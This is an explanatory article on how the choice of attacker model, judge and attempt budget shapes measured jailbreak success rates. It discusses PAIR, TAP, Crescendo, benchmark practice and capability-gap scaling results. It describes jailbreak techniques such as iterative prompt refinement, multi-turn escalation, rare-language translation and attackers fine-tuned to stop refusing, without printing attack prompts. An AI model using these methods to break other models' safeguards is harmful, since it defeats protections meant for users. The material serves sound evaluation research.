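# How the attacker model's capability and safety training affect measured jailbreak robustness

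## How an attacker model enters a robustness score

Companies train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware or for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Evaluators search for jailbreaks before and after a model's release, which is called red teaming, and often report the result as a single percentage that readers take as a measure of the model's robustness. Writing attacks by hand is slow and expensive, so much of the testing now uses a second language model, the attacker, to write them. The percentage then depends on both models. A low success rate may mean that the model under test is hard to break, but it may also mean that the attacker is bad at writing jailbreaks or declined to write them.

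### The attacker, the target and the judge

An automated jailbreak test has three roles. The attacker model receives a harmful goal from a benchmark and writes a message meant to make the target model comply with it. The target model, whose robustness the test measures, replies. The judge classifies the reply as a successful jailbreak or a failure. A judge can be another language model, a small classifier, or a list of refusal phrases. In many designs, the attacker then receives the reply, sometimes with a score, and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

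*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as a chain. The attacker draws a prompt at random given the request, the target draws a reply given the prompt, and the judge maps the request and reply to 1 or 0. The score is calculated from the judge's output, so it depends on the attacker and the judge as well as the target.

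Attacks differ in how much of the exchange the target sees. In a single-turn attack, the target sees one message with no history. The attacker may have revised that message many times, but each revision starts a new conversation. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which appears in most of this literature, is a single-turn attack. In a multi-turn attack, such as Crescendo, the attacker and target hold one continuing conversation, and the target's earlier replies remain in the context. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran three single-turn methods and Crescendo with the same set of attackers.

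The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the judge records a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts requests rather than attacks. If an evaluator allows 25 attempts at each request and one works, the request counts as a full success and the 24 failures don't affect the score. A suffix shows how many attempts are allowed, so ASR@1 measures success in a single attempt and ASR@25 measures success in any of 25.

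Chouldechova and colleagues also argue that an ASR estimates the probability that an attack succeeds for a stated population of requests, a stated criterion of success and stated conditions, which include the attacker's resources and information. On that view, the attacker model is one of the conditions, so changing it changes the quantity being estimated, even if both results appear in the same column of a table. They liken comparing such results to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

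Measured robustness here means how well a target resists a particular attacker under a particular judge and limit on attempts. Judge errors aside, it can overstate but not understate how well the target would resist the strongest possible attacker.

### Two readings of a low score

A target that complies with 5% of requests may recognise nearly every jailbreak attempt, or it may have faced few serious ones. The score fits both explanations equally well because the attacker is a confound, a factor other than the one under study that also affects the result. Panfilov and colleagues call attacker refusal a "confounding factor" and removed refusal behaviour from their attackers before testing, while Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, logged the turns on which the attacker refused.

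An attacker model can distort the score by lacking ability as well as by refusing. It has to understand the goal, work out from the target's refusal what went wrong, and write a better prompt, and weak models do this badly. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success drops off as the target's general capability overtakes the attacker's.

A more capable attacker model is not necessarily more willing to write jailbreaks. Many models that could serve as attackers have had safety training, and an instruction to write a jailbreak resembles the requests they learned to refuse. If the attacker refuses outright, the target receives no attack. The attacker may instead write a prompt that pursues a milder goal than the one it was given, which is harder to notice. A judge that compares the target's reply with the original goal then records a failed attack, and the robustness score counts this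 as resistance even though the target never received the intended attack.

The attacker can also be a related model from the target's developer, or the target itself. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) included an attack in which the target rewrites the request, answers it, and decides whether the answer was a refusal. Under the study's model judge, the attack scored 0% against Llama 2-7B, 64% against Vicuna-7B and 4% against Qwen3-8B. These figures can't be used to rank the three targets by robustness, because the attacker changed every time the target did. Llama 2 could have scored 0% because it defended well, because it rewrote the request badly, or because it was reluctant to rewrite it.

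Results from Feng and colleagues show that the choice of attacker can change which target looks safer. One of their attackers, ADV-LLM, is a version of Llama-3-8B trained to attack itself. Given 1,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 100% of requests against the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and on 75% against GPT-4.1-mini, a model from another developer. Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model that other researchers had trained to write jailbreaks, reached 98.7% against the Llama model and 99.97% against GPT-4.1-mini under the same judge. GPT-4.1-mini therefore looks clearly safer than the Llama model when ADV-LLM is the attacker but, if anything, marginally less safe when Jailbreak-R1 is. The obvious explanation is that ADV-LLM is closely related to the Llama target, but the two attackers also use quite different methods, so the comparison cannot show that this relationship alone caused the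 reversal.

If a study uses the same attacker against every target, and the attacker is equally reluctant each time, its reluctance lowers all the scores. The scores are then wrong, but the ranking of the targets may well still be correct. The reluctance is a bigger problem when readers treat the scores as absolute measures of safety or compare them across studies with different attackers, or when the attacker's behaviour varies with the target.

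### A model with two probabilities

A small model makes the size of the problem visible. Let e be the chance that the attacker, when its turn comes, makes a valid attempt, meaning a message that pursues the assigned goal and reaches the target. Let s be the chance that a valid attempt succeeds. An invalid attempt cannot succeed, so for a single attempt

measured ASR = e·s.

Now give the attacker N independent attempts at the same request. All of them fail with probability (1 − e·s)^N, and so

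measured ASR = 1 − (1 − e·s)^N.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) derives the general form of this expression for any task that a model can try repeatedly. This section only splits the paper's single probability of success into e and s. Refusals and softened attacks lower e. Lack of skill mostly lowers s, although a weak attacker that loses track of its goal also lowers e. Relatedness could affect either.

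Suppose a valid attempt succeeds one time in ten, so s = 0.10, and the evaluator allows ten attempts. The table keeps the target and the attacker's skill constant and varies only how often the attacker complies. The value e = 0.15 is based on Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary experiments, in which GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

| Chance of a valid attempt (e) | ASR, one attempt | ASR, ten attempts | Requests with no valid attempt in ten | Attempts needed for 65% |
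|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% | 0% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 40% | 0.1% | 21 |
| 0.15 | 1.5% | 14% | 20% | 70 |

With ten attempts per request, a fully willing attacker breaks the target on two requests in three, while a reluctant one with e = 0.15 breaks the same target on one in seven. The reluctant attacker makes an average of 1.5 valid attempts per request. It makes none on about a fifth of requests, yet the usual scoring method counts each of these as a success for the target. The gap narrows with more attempts. At 100 attempts, the willing attacker succeeds almost every time and the reluctant one succeeds 78% of the time. Reluctance therefore distorts scores most in tests with small attempt budgets.

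The formula contains e and s only as a product, so the score cannot separate them. An ASR of 14% after ten attempts fits an attacker with e = 0.15 facing a target with s = 0.10. It fits just as well a fully willing attacker facing a target with s = 0.015, which is more than six times as hard to break on any one valid attempt. To tell these cases apart the evaluator needs a second measurement, and the natural one is a count of the turns on which the attacker did what it was told. With e in hand, s follows from rearranging the formula:

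s = [1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/N)] / e.

Even after a perfect correction for e, the score depends on both the attacker and the target. In the model, s is the chance that this attacker's valid attempts succeed against this target, and a more capable attacker would have a higher s. Counting the attacker's refusals corrects for its willingness to attack but not for its ability.

### What independence leaves out

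The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same probability of success. Real attempts depart from this in several ways, some of which raise the score and some of which lower it.

Requests vary in difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the formula describes each single request well, but the average over a benchmark climbs more slowly, because a few requests have tiny chances of success and usually take many attempts. In a hypothetical benchmark where half the requests have s = 0.20 and the other half s = 0, the average is still 0.10, but ten attempts by a fully willing attacker give a score of 45% instead of 65%, and no number of attempts will raise it past 50%. Feng and colleagues account for this variation by assuming that the chances of success across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. They estimate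 its shape from 100 attempts per request and predict ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, against 12 for a method that plugs each request's observed rate into the simple formula. The variation also affects rankings. In one of their tests against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on a single attempt, but more often by the fifteenth.

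An attacker might also refuse the same requests every time, rather than refusing at random. If it always refuses 85% of the requests and always helps with the rest, the ten-attempt score in the example is 10% (15% of 65%) rather than 14%. More attempts can't raise that score above 15%, whereas they would keep raising it if refusals were random. The requests the attacker refuses may also be the most harmful ones, in which case the test doesn't measure the target's robustness on the requests that matter most to an evaluator.

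When an attacker reads the target's last reply before writing its next message, its attempts are not independent, and this can affect the score. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on 100 requests with Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker and allowed it one, two or three rounds of revision. With the best of three instruction templates for the attacker, ASR against Mistral-7B rose from 24% after one round to 47% after two and 69% after three. Three independent attempts at the first-round rate would have given about 56%, so the later rounds seem to have been more effective than the first. Against the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, ASR rose from 35% to 75%, close to the 73% expected from independent attempts, so the revisions may have added little beyond extra chances. The template also mattered, since with the same attacker model the other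 two reached only 53% and 55% against Mistral-7B after three rounds.

Longer conversations can also have the opposite effect. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests, which ran for up to ten turns, most successes came on the first turn, and conversations that did not end in a jailbreak tended to settle into refusal by the later turns. In earlier, longer trial runs, the attacker gradually lost its assigned goal and began to echo the target's friendly tone, a failure he calls attacker drift. In the model, s falls over the conversation in the first case and e falls in the second. Stopping rules also make turns depend on each other. His protocol ends a conversation when the attacker refuses twice in a row. This is sensible, but under that rule an attacker with e = 0.15 would end 72% of its conversations before the target received a single message.

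The simple model is still useful for estimating the direction and rough size of the error, but it should not be used to convert one study's published ASR into the ASR another attacker would have achieved.

### The judge and the number of attempts

The robustness score depends on how replies are scored as well as on the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier assigns each reply a risk score. A model judge, Qwen3-30B, uses a written rubric to assess whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

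One of the attacks translates the request into a language that is rare in training data and translates the reply back. Across the 150 combinations of request and target, keyword matching counted 144 successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the model judge 4 (2.7%). This was the strongest of the eight attacks by keyword matching and the weakest by the model judge. Of the 50 final replies from Vicuna, the researchers found that 31 only translated the request back into English without answering it. Such replies explain much of the disagreement, because they contain no refusal phrase for keyword matching to detect but give no help with the request.

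The classifier doesn't always fall between the other two. It recorded no successes for an attack based on nested fiction, while the model judge counted 56 of 150.

The study covers only 50 requests and three models of modest size, the full experiment was not repeated, and nobody has checked the model judge against human labels in this setting. The 2.7% should therefore not be read as an error-free true rate. These limits hardly affect the point at issue, since the rates differed by 93 percentage points with the attack and the targets unchanged. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison and found much smaller gaps, though one could still mislead. They applied eight judges to identical replies from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Under an attack that uses no attacker model, the rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge, OpenAI's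 moderation classifier, rated Llama-3 the more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests, rated Llama-2 the more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), though that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A human annotator found little difference between the two models.

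The number of attempts allowed enters the same formula as the attacker's willingness. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds about 60% of the time within 90 attempts, even though its chance per attempt stays the same. Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed replies as successes and its errors are independent, it will credit about 39.5% of requests with a success after 50 attempts, even if no reply was harmful. The study's rankings shifted when the researchers changed the number of replies allowed. Against Vicuna, the self-rewriting attack led the fiction attack by 64% to 32% under the original settings, but trailed it by 16% to 66% when both had at most five replies per request. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies does not fully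 explain the reversal.

Repetition alone can produce a high score, without any attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its output set high. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one reply as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar with 100 repetitions at an ordinary randomness setting, and their model judge counted 50% of the requests as successes. An attacker model's ASR@50 therefore means little without the score from plain repetition on the same target.

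A comparison of two attackers therefore needs the same requests, the same number of attempts and the same judge, and the judge should have had no part in producing either attack. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B was the model judge and also wrote the messages for the attack it scored highest, at an average of 52.7%. A separate classifier gave the same attack 6.7%.

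## The attackers chosen for early jailbreak benchmarks

The researchers who built the first automated jailbreak attacks wanted an attacker model that wrote good prompts and was willing to write harmful ones. In 2023 it was hard to get both, so they mostly chose willing models over better writers. Later benchmarks reused their methods and often the same kind of attacker.

### PAIR and the choice of Vicuna

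Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker. Vicuna is an open-weight chat model derived from Meta's Llama 2. PAIR's system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation starts, describes the attacker's role, and they said only open-weight models let users change this prompt. They therefore considered Llama 2 and Vicuna, the two open models most common in the literature. They rejected Llama 2 because it often refused even harmless requests, and they thought Vicuna wrote as expressively but with fewer restraints.

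One comparison tested both Vicuna and GPT-3.5 as attackers, because GPT-3.5 had beaten Vicuna on standard benchmarks. The target was Google's PaLM-2, which kept OpenAI models from appearing on both sides. With 50 requests from AdvBench and up to 60 queries per request, Vicuna succeeded on 72% of requests and GPT-3.5 on 58%.

Chao and colleagues suggest three reasons why GPT-3.5, the more capable model, did worse than Vicuna. Vicuna had fewer safeguards and may have been more likely to use unethical approaches. It may also have followed the system prompt more faithfully. Finally, the researchers could control the format of Vicuna's output more tightly, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to comment in its first reply on a previous attempt that had never happened. Only the first reason concerns safety training, and without a count of GPT-3.5's refusals, there is no way to tell how much of the 14-point gap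 that reason explains.

The gap of seven requests (36 against 29) is also small for a test of this size. Two equally good attackers would differ by at least that much about one time in seven, treating the two runs as independent samples. The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. PAIR asks the attacker to comment on its last attempt before revising it, and when the researchers dropped this step, Vicuna's score fell from 72% to 56%.

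As an attacker, Vicuna doesn't seem to have learned much from feedback. In a test against GPT-3.5, most jailbreaks came on the first or second query of a run, and runs of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker could get stuck repeating itself. The early clustering is partly a selection effect, since the easy requests drop out first. Still, Chao and colleagues concluded that 60 queries were better used on 20 runs of three rounds than on a few long runs.

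### TAP kept the attacker and changed the search

Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which extends PAIR. The attacker writes several revisions of each prompt instead of one. A second model, the evaluator, discards revisions that stray from the assigned goal, and the target receives the rest. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and the attacker continues from the highest-scoring prompts.

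Mehrotra and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the attacker. Ideally it would be a large model that can make sense of a long and complicated history, but it must not refuse to write prompts for harmful requests. They followed PAIR and used Vicuna-13B. They compared two evaluators but no other attackers, and left finding a better attacker to future work.

The TAP paper reports that in its runs of PAIR, most of the prompts Vicuna wrote were off-topic, meaning that they no longer asked for the information in the assigned goal. In its runs of TAP, the evaluator discarded about half of the prompts. An off-topic prompt is not a valid attempt in the two-probability model of the previous section, so an attacker that never refuses can still have an e of about 0.5. Off-topic prompts also made further off-topic prompts more likely when they stayed in the attacker's history. Choosing a weak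 but willing attacker therefore replaced refusals with off-topic prompts, which are harder to spot in a log.

Filtering out off-topic prompts raised TAP's success rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 72% to 84% of requests and reduced the average number of queries from 55.4 to 22.5. The table compares PAIR and TAP on the same 50 requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge throughout.

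| Target | PAIR, original results | PAIR, re-run by Mehrotra and colleagues | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | not tested | 44% | 84% |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 86% | 98% |

GPT-4-Turbo resisted most of Vicuna's attacks in the PAIR re-run, but the same Vicuna model jailbroke it on 84% of requests when used with a better search procedure. The PAIR re-run alone therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4-Turbo resists attacks by a model like Vicuna, because the strength of an attack also depends on the search procedure.

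The two PAIR columns also cast doubt on the earlier comparison between Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The re-run used the same attacker and judge as the original, but its score against PaLM-2 was 14 points higher. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in the attacker and to changes in the closed models over time. Replacing Vicuna with GPT-3.5 had also changed the score by 14 points, so the comparison is weak evidence that Vicuna was the better attacker, although it shows no sign that GPT-3.5's greater general ability helped.

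Both papers drew conclusions about targets from this single attacker. Chao and colleagues took the 10% success rate against Llama 2 as evidence that its safety training worked. Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that more capable models are easier to break, since the GPT models and PaLM-2 were jailbroken much more often than Llama 2. But GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that needs no attacker model, succeeded on 54% of the requests against Llama 2. GCG uses the target's weights to search for an effective string of text. It succeeded on 98% against Vicuna, so Llama 2 was the harder target under GCG too. Llama 2's safety training did make it harder to break, but scores between 0% and 10% greatly overstated the effect.

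The 2023 claim about capable models, which was based largely on one Llama 2 model, has held up less well. Panfilov and colleagues tested many more targets and found that more capable models are generally harder to break, with the Llama 2 models as unusually robust exceptions.

### How benchmarks passed the choice on

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2024, made these attacks part of a standard test. It ran PAIR and TAP with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI that was newer and stronger than Vicuna. Panfilov and colleagues name Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B as the typical attackers of earlier work and say that researchers kept to such models because safety-aligned ones usually refuse to take part in red teaming. For their own PAIR and TAP runs, Panfilov and colleagues adapted HarmBench's code but used different attackers.

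*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a second benchmark, with 100 harmful requests and a public leaderboard. Chao also led the work on PAIR, and the PAIR runs in JailbreakBench also used Mixtral as the attacker. The benchmark standardises how researchers test defences but not how they implement attacks, because a good attack may have to be tailored to the defence it faces. This is sensible, but it leaves the attacker model as a detail of each submission. The leaderboard shown in the paper lists the target, defence, attack, level of access, number of queries and success rate, but not the attacker model, and the note beside PAIR says only "LLM-assisted attack". The benchmark does store each attack's settings with its prompts, so readers can look there for more detail.

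Old attackers also remain in use through stored prompts. JailbreakBench publishes successful and unsuccessful prompts so that other researchers can reuse them, and some did so within two months. An evaluator who sends them to a new model is running a transfer attack, in which the attacker never sees the new target's replies. This can make the target look much safer than a direct attack would. In the original PAIR experiments, 6% of the prompts that jailbroke Vicuna also jailbroke GPT-4, while a direct attack on GPT-4 succeeded on 62% of requests. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of prompts and the second is a share of requests, with up to 60 tries at each. But an evaluator who had only the old prompts would see the lower figure. JailbreakBench warns that transfer attacks from undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate against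 a defence.

Safety training also interfered with judging. The JailbreakBench team found that Llama-3-70B often refused to grade replies under PAIR's judge instructions, but became one of their two most accurate judges after they rewrote the instructions. The smaller Llama-3-8B often refused even with the new instructions. How often a model refuses a role therefore depends partly on its instructions.

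### Crescendo and the GPT-4 attacker

Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft first described in 2024, was originally tested with GPT-4 as the attacker, rather than the usual model with weak safety training. GPT-4 mostly refused that role in Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary experiments, but the instructions were different. Crescendo approaches the prohibited request gradually, and a message that takes one small step in a conversation looks less objectionable than a complete jailbreak prompt. The version of GPT-4 may also have been different.

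Crescendo did less well when Panfilov and colleagues re-ran it with open-weight attackers. On an equal query budget, it fell behind PAIR and TAP overall, although both it and PAP, a single-turn attack built on persuasion techniques, had higher success rates on the more robust targets. The researchers attribute Crescendo's original success to its "highly capable GPT-4 attacker".

The lack of a GPT-4 attacker could plausibly explain Crescendo's lower rank, since the study also found that attack success rises with the attacker's general ability. But all the attacks in the re-run used the same pool of attackers, so PAIR and TAP had no GPT-4 either. The attacker can therefore explain the lower rank only if a strong attacker helps Crescendo more than it helps the other two. It might well, because an attacker in a long conversation has to keep track of its goal and adjust to each reply, while a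 PAIR attacker only has to write one good message. The study doesn't test this, because it never runs Crescendo with GPT-4 or a similar model as the attacker.

Several other parts of the set-up changed at the same time, and the code is one alternative explanation. Panfilov and colleagues took PAIR and TAP from HarmBench but used a third-party implementation of Crescendo from the company AIM Intelligence. If that version was less effective than Microsoft's, it would lower Crescendo's results without affecting those of PAIR or TAP.

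The query budget may have hurt it as well. If every turn of a conversation counts as one query, a budget of 25 allows 25 separate PAIR prompts, any of which could succeed on its own, but only two and a half ten-turn conversations. An equal budget is fair for comparing what the methods achieve per query, but less obviously right for comparing how likely each is to work when carried through to the end.

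The re-run also changed the judge inside the attack. Earlier studies, including the original Crescendo work, used a highly capable model such as GPT-4 to give the attacker feedback, but here each attacker graded its own attempts. The effect of a poor judge depends on how the attack uses its verdicts. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as TAP's evaluator, the success rate against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to about 4%, because GPT-3.5 repeatedly labelled failed attempts as jailbreaks and ended the search early. Panfilov and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having a separate judge score every reply afterwards. Under that scoring, changing the inner judge made almost no difference to ASR@25, but they tested this only on PAIR, with two attackers. In Crescendo, a wrong verdict on one turn could misdirect all later turns.

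Other changes applied to all the attacks. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the safety instructions that Meta wrote for Llama 2, used the first 50 requests from HarmBench instead of AdvBench requests, and included many newer targets. These changes make it unwise to compare Crescendo's scores in the two papers directly. They explain its rank within the re-run only if they lowered Crescendo's scores more than those of PAIR and TAP.

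Panfilov and colleagues note that Havaei and colleagues (2025) also found TAP well ahead of Crescendo, which makes the ranking more credible but does little to explain it. The attribution to GPT-4 is only a reasonable guess. A direct test would run Crescendo and TAP with both GPT-4 and an open attacker, using the same code for each method, and check whether switching from GPT-4 to the open attacker weakens Crescendo more than TAP. On robust targets, Crescendo beat PAIR and TAP with open attackers, which already counts against the stronger claim that Crescendo is only useful with an attacker as capable as GPT-4.

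GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), a multi-turn attack that Pavlova and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, uses a helpful-only model as the attacker, meaning one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Such a model is unlikely to refuse the role, so its developer doesn't have to choose a weak model to avoid refusals. The attacker learns jailbreak techniques from examples in its instructions. Developers rarely release their helpful-only models, so an outside group that wants to reproduce a result has to substitute another attacker, and then faces the same uncertainty as in the Crescendo re-run.

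### Old attackers against new targets

PAIR and TAP are still standard baselines. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both against eight targets, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The methods were nearly three years old by then, although they can be run with newer attacker models.

In their own attack, Wen and colleagues split the attacker's job between two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plans, studies failed attempts and maintains a library of attack strategies. When a strategy needs a language model to rewrite the request, the attack uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much less capable open-weight model with 7 billion parameters that Alibaba released in 2024. The rewritten prompts were sent to some of the strongest systems of 2026.

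This arrangement partly avoids the old trade-off, because the model that writes the prompts no longer has to supply the strategy. Expanding the library raised ASR against GPT-5.4 on AdvBench by 48.6 percentage points, with the same two models running the attack. Part of that rise may come from extra attempts, since the second stage retries the requests that failed in the first and adds its successes to the total. Even so, an evaluator who stopped after the first stage would have reported that GPT-5.4 was far more robust.

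Other recent studies also use small attackers from earlier years, though not necessarily Vicuna. In 2026, for example, Maple and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, though it was a reasonable match for their targets, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters. A few studies can't show how common the practice is across the field, but they do suggest that the habit of using a small, convenient attacker has lasted more than the use of any particular model.

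Keeping an old attacker makes scores from different years easier to compare, but the gap in capability between attacker and target still changes with each new generation of targets. Suppose that a Vicuna attacker broke a target from 2023 on 60% of requests and breaks a target from 2026 on 5%. The newer model may have better safety training. It may also be so much more capable than Vicuna that Vicuna's prompts no longer work on it, in which case the 5% would be little evidence of how it fares against a modern attacker. Or its developer may have trained it on published PAIR prompts, a use that JailbreakBench recommends for its collection, and the target might recognise the style of one old attacker without being much more robust to others.

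To help separate these cases, an evaluator can run an old attacker and its replacement on the same old and new targets, with the same judge and budget, before retiring the old attacker. Suppose the old attacker scores 60% against the older target and 5% against the newer one, as above, while a stronger replacement scores 95% and 70%. The newer model would rank as safer with either attacker, but it would look almost immune if tested only with the old one. The older target should be an open-weight model such as Llama 2, because closed models can change between tests, as Mehrotra and colleagues suspected when their PAIR scores differed from the original ones.

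## Twenty-two attackers tested against 29 targets

Finding out whether the attacker's influence follows a pattern takes many attackers and many targets. Panfilov and colleagues tested 22 attackers against 29 targets. They first released the study in May 2025 as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, with more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The February 2026 version, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers more than 600 pairs and replaces "Laws" in the title with "Trends". "Trends" suits the evidence better because the study fits curves to observed scores and doesn't establish what produces them.

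### Design of the grid

All 22 attackers were unlocked models, meaning open-weight models that the researchers had fine-tuned to remove most of their refusals. In the two-probability model, this pushes e, the chance of a valid attempt, towards 1, so differences between attackers mostly reflect s, the chance that a valid attempt works. However, a weak attacker can still stray from its goal without refusing, and the fine-tuning can also change how well a model writes.

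Panfilov and colleagues ran four attack methods (PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo) on the first 50 requests in HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts at each request. During each attack, the attacker graded its own attempts. A separate judge later decided which replies counted as jailbreaks.

A single cell in the grid is weak evidence about its pair of models, because 50 requests is a small sample. If an attacker's long-run success rate is 31%, its score on 50 requests will usually fall between 18% and 44%. An attacker with a long-run rate of 3% will have no successes about one time in five. A full grid of 22 by 29 has 638 cells, though, and the pattern across hundreds of cells can still be reliable.

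The researchers placed attackers and targets on one scale using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects including law, psychology and physics. Most questions have ten options, so a model that guesses scores about 0.10. The best attacker in the grid scored 0.62.

### Better attackers and harder targets

Attack success rises almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. Panfilov and colleagues report a correlation above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. The relationship is strong on either figure, and 22 attackers are too few to distinguish between them. In a sample of this size, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.95, and one of 0.84 has an interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.93. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because some of the attackers belong to the same model lines and so are not independent.

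So among attackers that no longer refuse, the more capable ones do better. This gives some support to the view that safety training held GPT-3.5 back when it did worse than Vicuna in the 2023 PAIR comparison.

More capable targets are harder to break, and their vulnerability falls steeply once their MMLU-Pro score passes that of the strongest attacker. The target's score statistically accounts for 83% of the variation in vulnerability (R² = 0.83).

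The drop comes at 0.62 because no attacker in the pool scored higher, so 0.62 is not a threshold at which models become safe. If the best attacker had scored only 0.40, targets would presumably have begun to look robust at a lower score. A target at 0.70 would presumably have looked fairly weak against a pool that reached 0.85.

The study's third finding is that scores on the exam's social-science subjects predict attack strength better than scores on its STEM subjects. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a reason for developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. Their reasoning is plausible, since all four methods rely on persuading the target.

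The exam is a rather indirect test of it. A psychology question tests what a model knows about people, and a model might know a lot about persuasion without being persuasive. Scores in different subjects also tend to rise together, so the comparison depends on the modest differences that remain among 22 models. Heavy training on mathematics could also weaken the STEM correlation, whether or not persuasion matters, by raising some models' STEM scores without making them any better at writing jailbreaks. A better test would vary the persuasiveness of attackers with the same overall score and measure whether the more persuasive ones succeed more often.

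### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues combine the attacker trend and the target trend in one variable, the capability gap. Subtracting one exam score from the other would be the obvious way to define it, but that would treat a step from 0.50 to 0.55 as equal to a step from 0.90 to 0.95, and the second step removes half of the model's remaining errors. They use the logit of each score instead:

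logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds of a right answer. A model at 0.50 has odds of 1 and a logit of 0, and a model at 0.80 has odds of 4 and a logit of about 1.39. The capability gap, δ, is

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

It is zero when the two models have the same score and negative when the target is the more capable one. The researchers apply the same transformation to the attack success rate and fit a straight line for each target:

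logit(ASR) = kδ + b.

The slope k measures how strongly success responds to the attacker's capability. The intercept b sets the success rate of an attacker that exactly matches the target. For the median target, k is 1.73 and b is −0.79, so

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

Solving for the success rate gives an S-shaped curve:

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(0.79 − 1.73δ)).

For example, a target that scores 0.62 has a logit of 0.49, and an attacker that scores 0.25 has a logit of −1.10, so the gap is −1.59. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −3.54, which corresponds on the curve to a success rate of about 3%. The table shows the same calculation for two stronger attackers.

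| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Gap δ | 1.73δ − 0.79 | Predicted ASR | Requests resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.59 | −3.54 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.40 | −0.90 | −2.34 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.62 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% | 69% |

An evaluator with the weakest of these attackers could report that the target resists 97% of harmful requests, and an evaluator with the strongest would report 69% for the same target. Both would have run the test correctly. No attacker in the example refuses anything, so the whole difference comes from the attackers' skill.

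Some readers may find the curve easier to follow in odds. Removing the logarithms gives

odds of success = 0.45 × (attacker's odds ÷ target's odds)^1.73,

where the odds on the right are those of a correct exam answer. If an attacker doubles its odds on the exam, the odds of a jailbreak rise by a factor of about 3.3. For small success rates, where odds and rates are nearly the same thing, this means that the ASR roughly triples.

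An S-shaped curve and the almost straight line for attackers can both be right, because the line shows average results over many targets, and an average of S-curves that rise at different places is much straighter than any one of them. For example, averaging the median curve over four hypothetical targets at 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85 gives success rates of 5%, 11%, 18%, 27% and 37% for attackers at 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. These rates curve upwards slightly, but with real data the curve would be hard to tell from a straight line.

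Psychologists who design exams use an equation of the same form, the two-parameter logistic model, to relate a student's ability to the difficulty of a question. In a jailbreak test, the attacker corresponds to the student and the target to the question. A question's pass rate depends on the students who tried it as well as its difficulty, so a question that only weak students have tried may have a pass rate near zero without being very hard.

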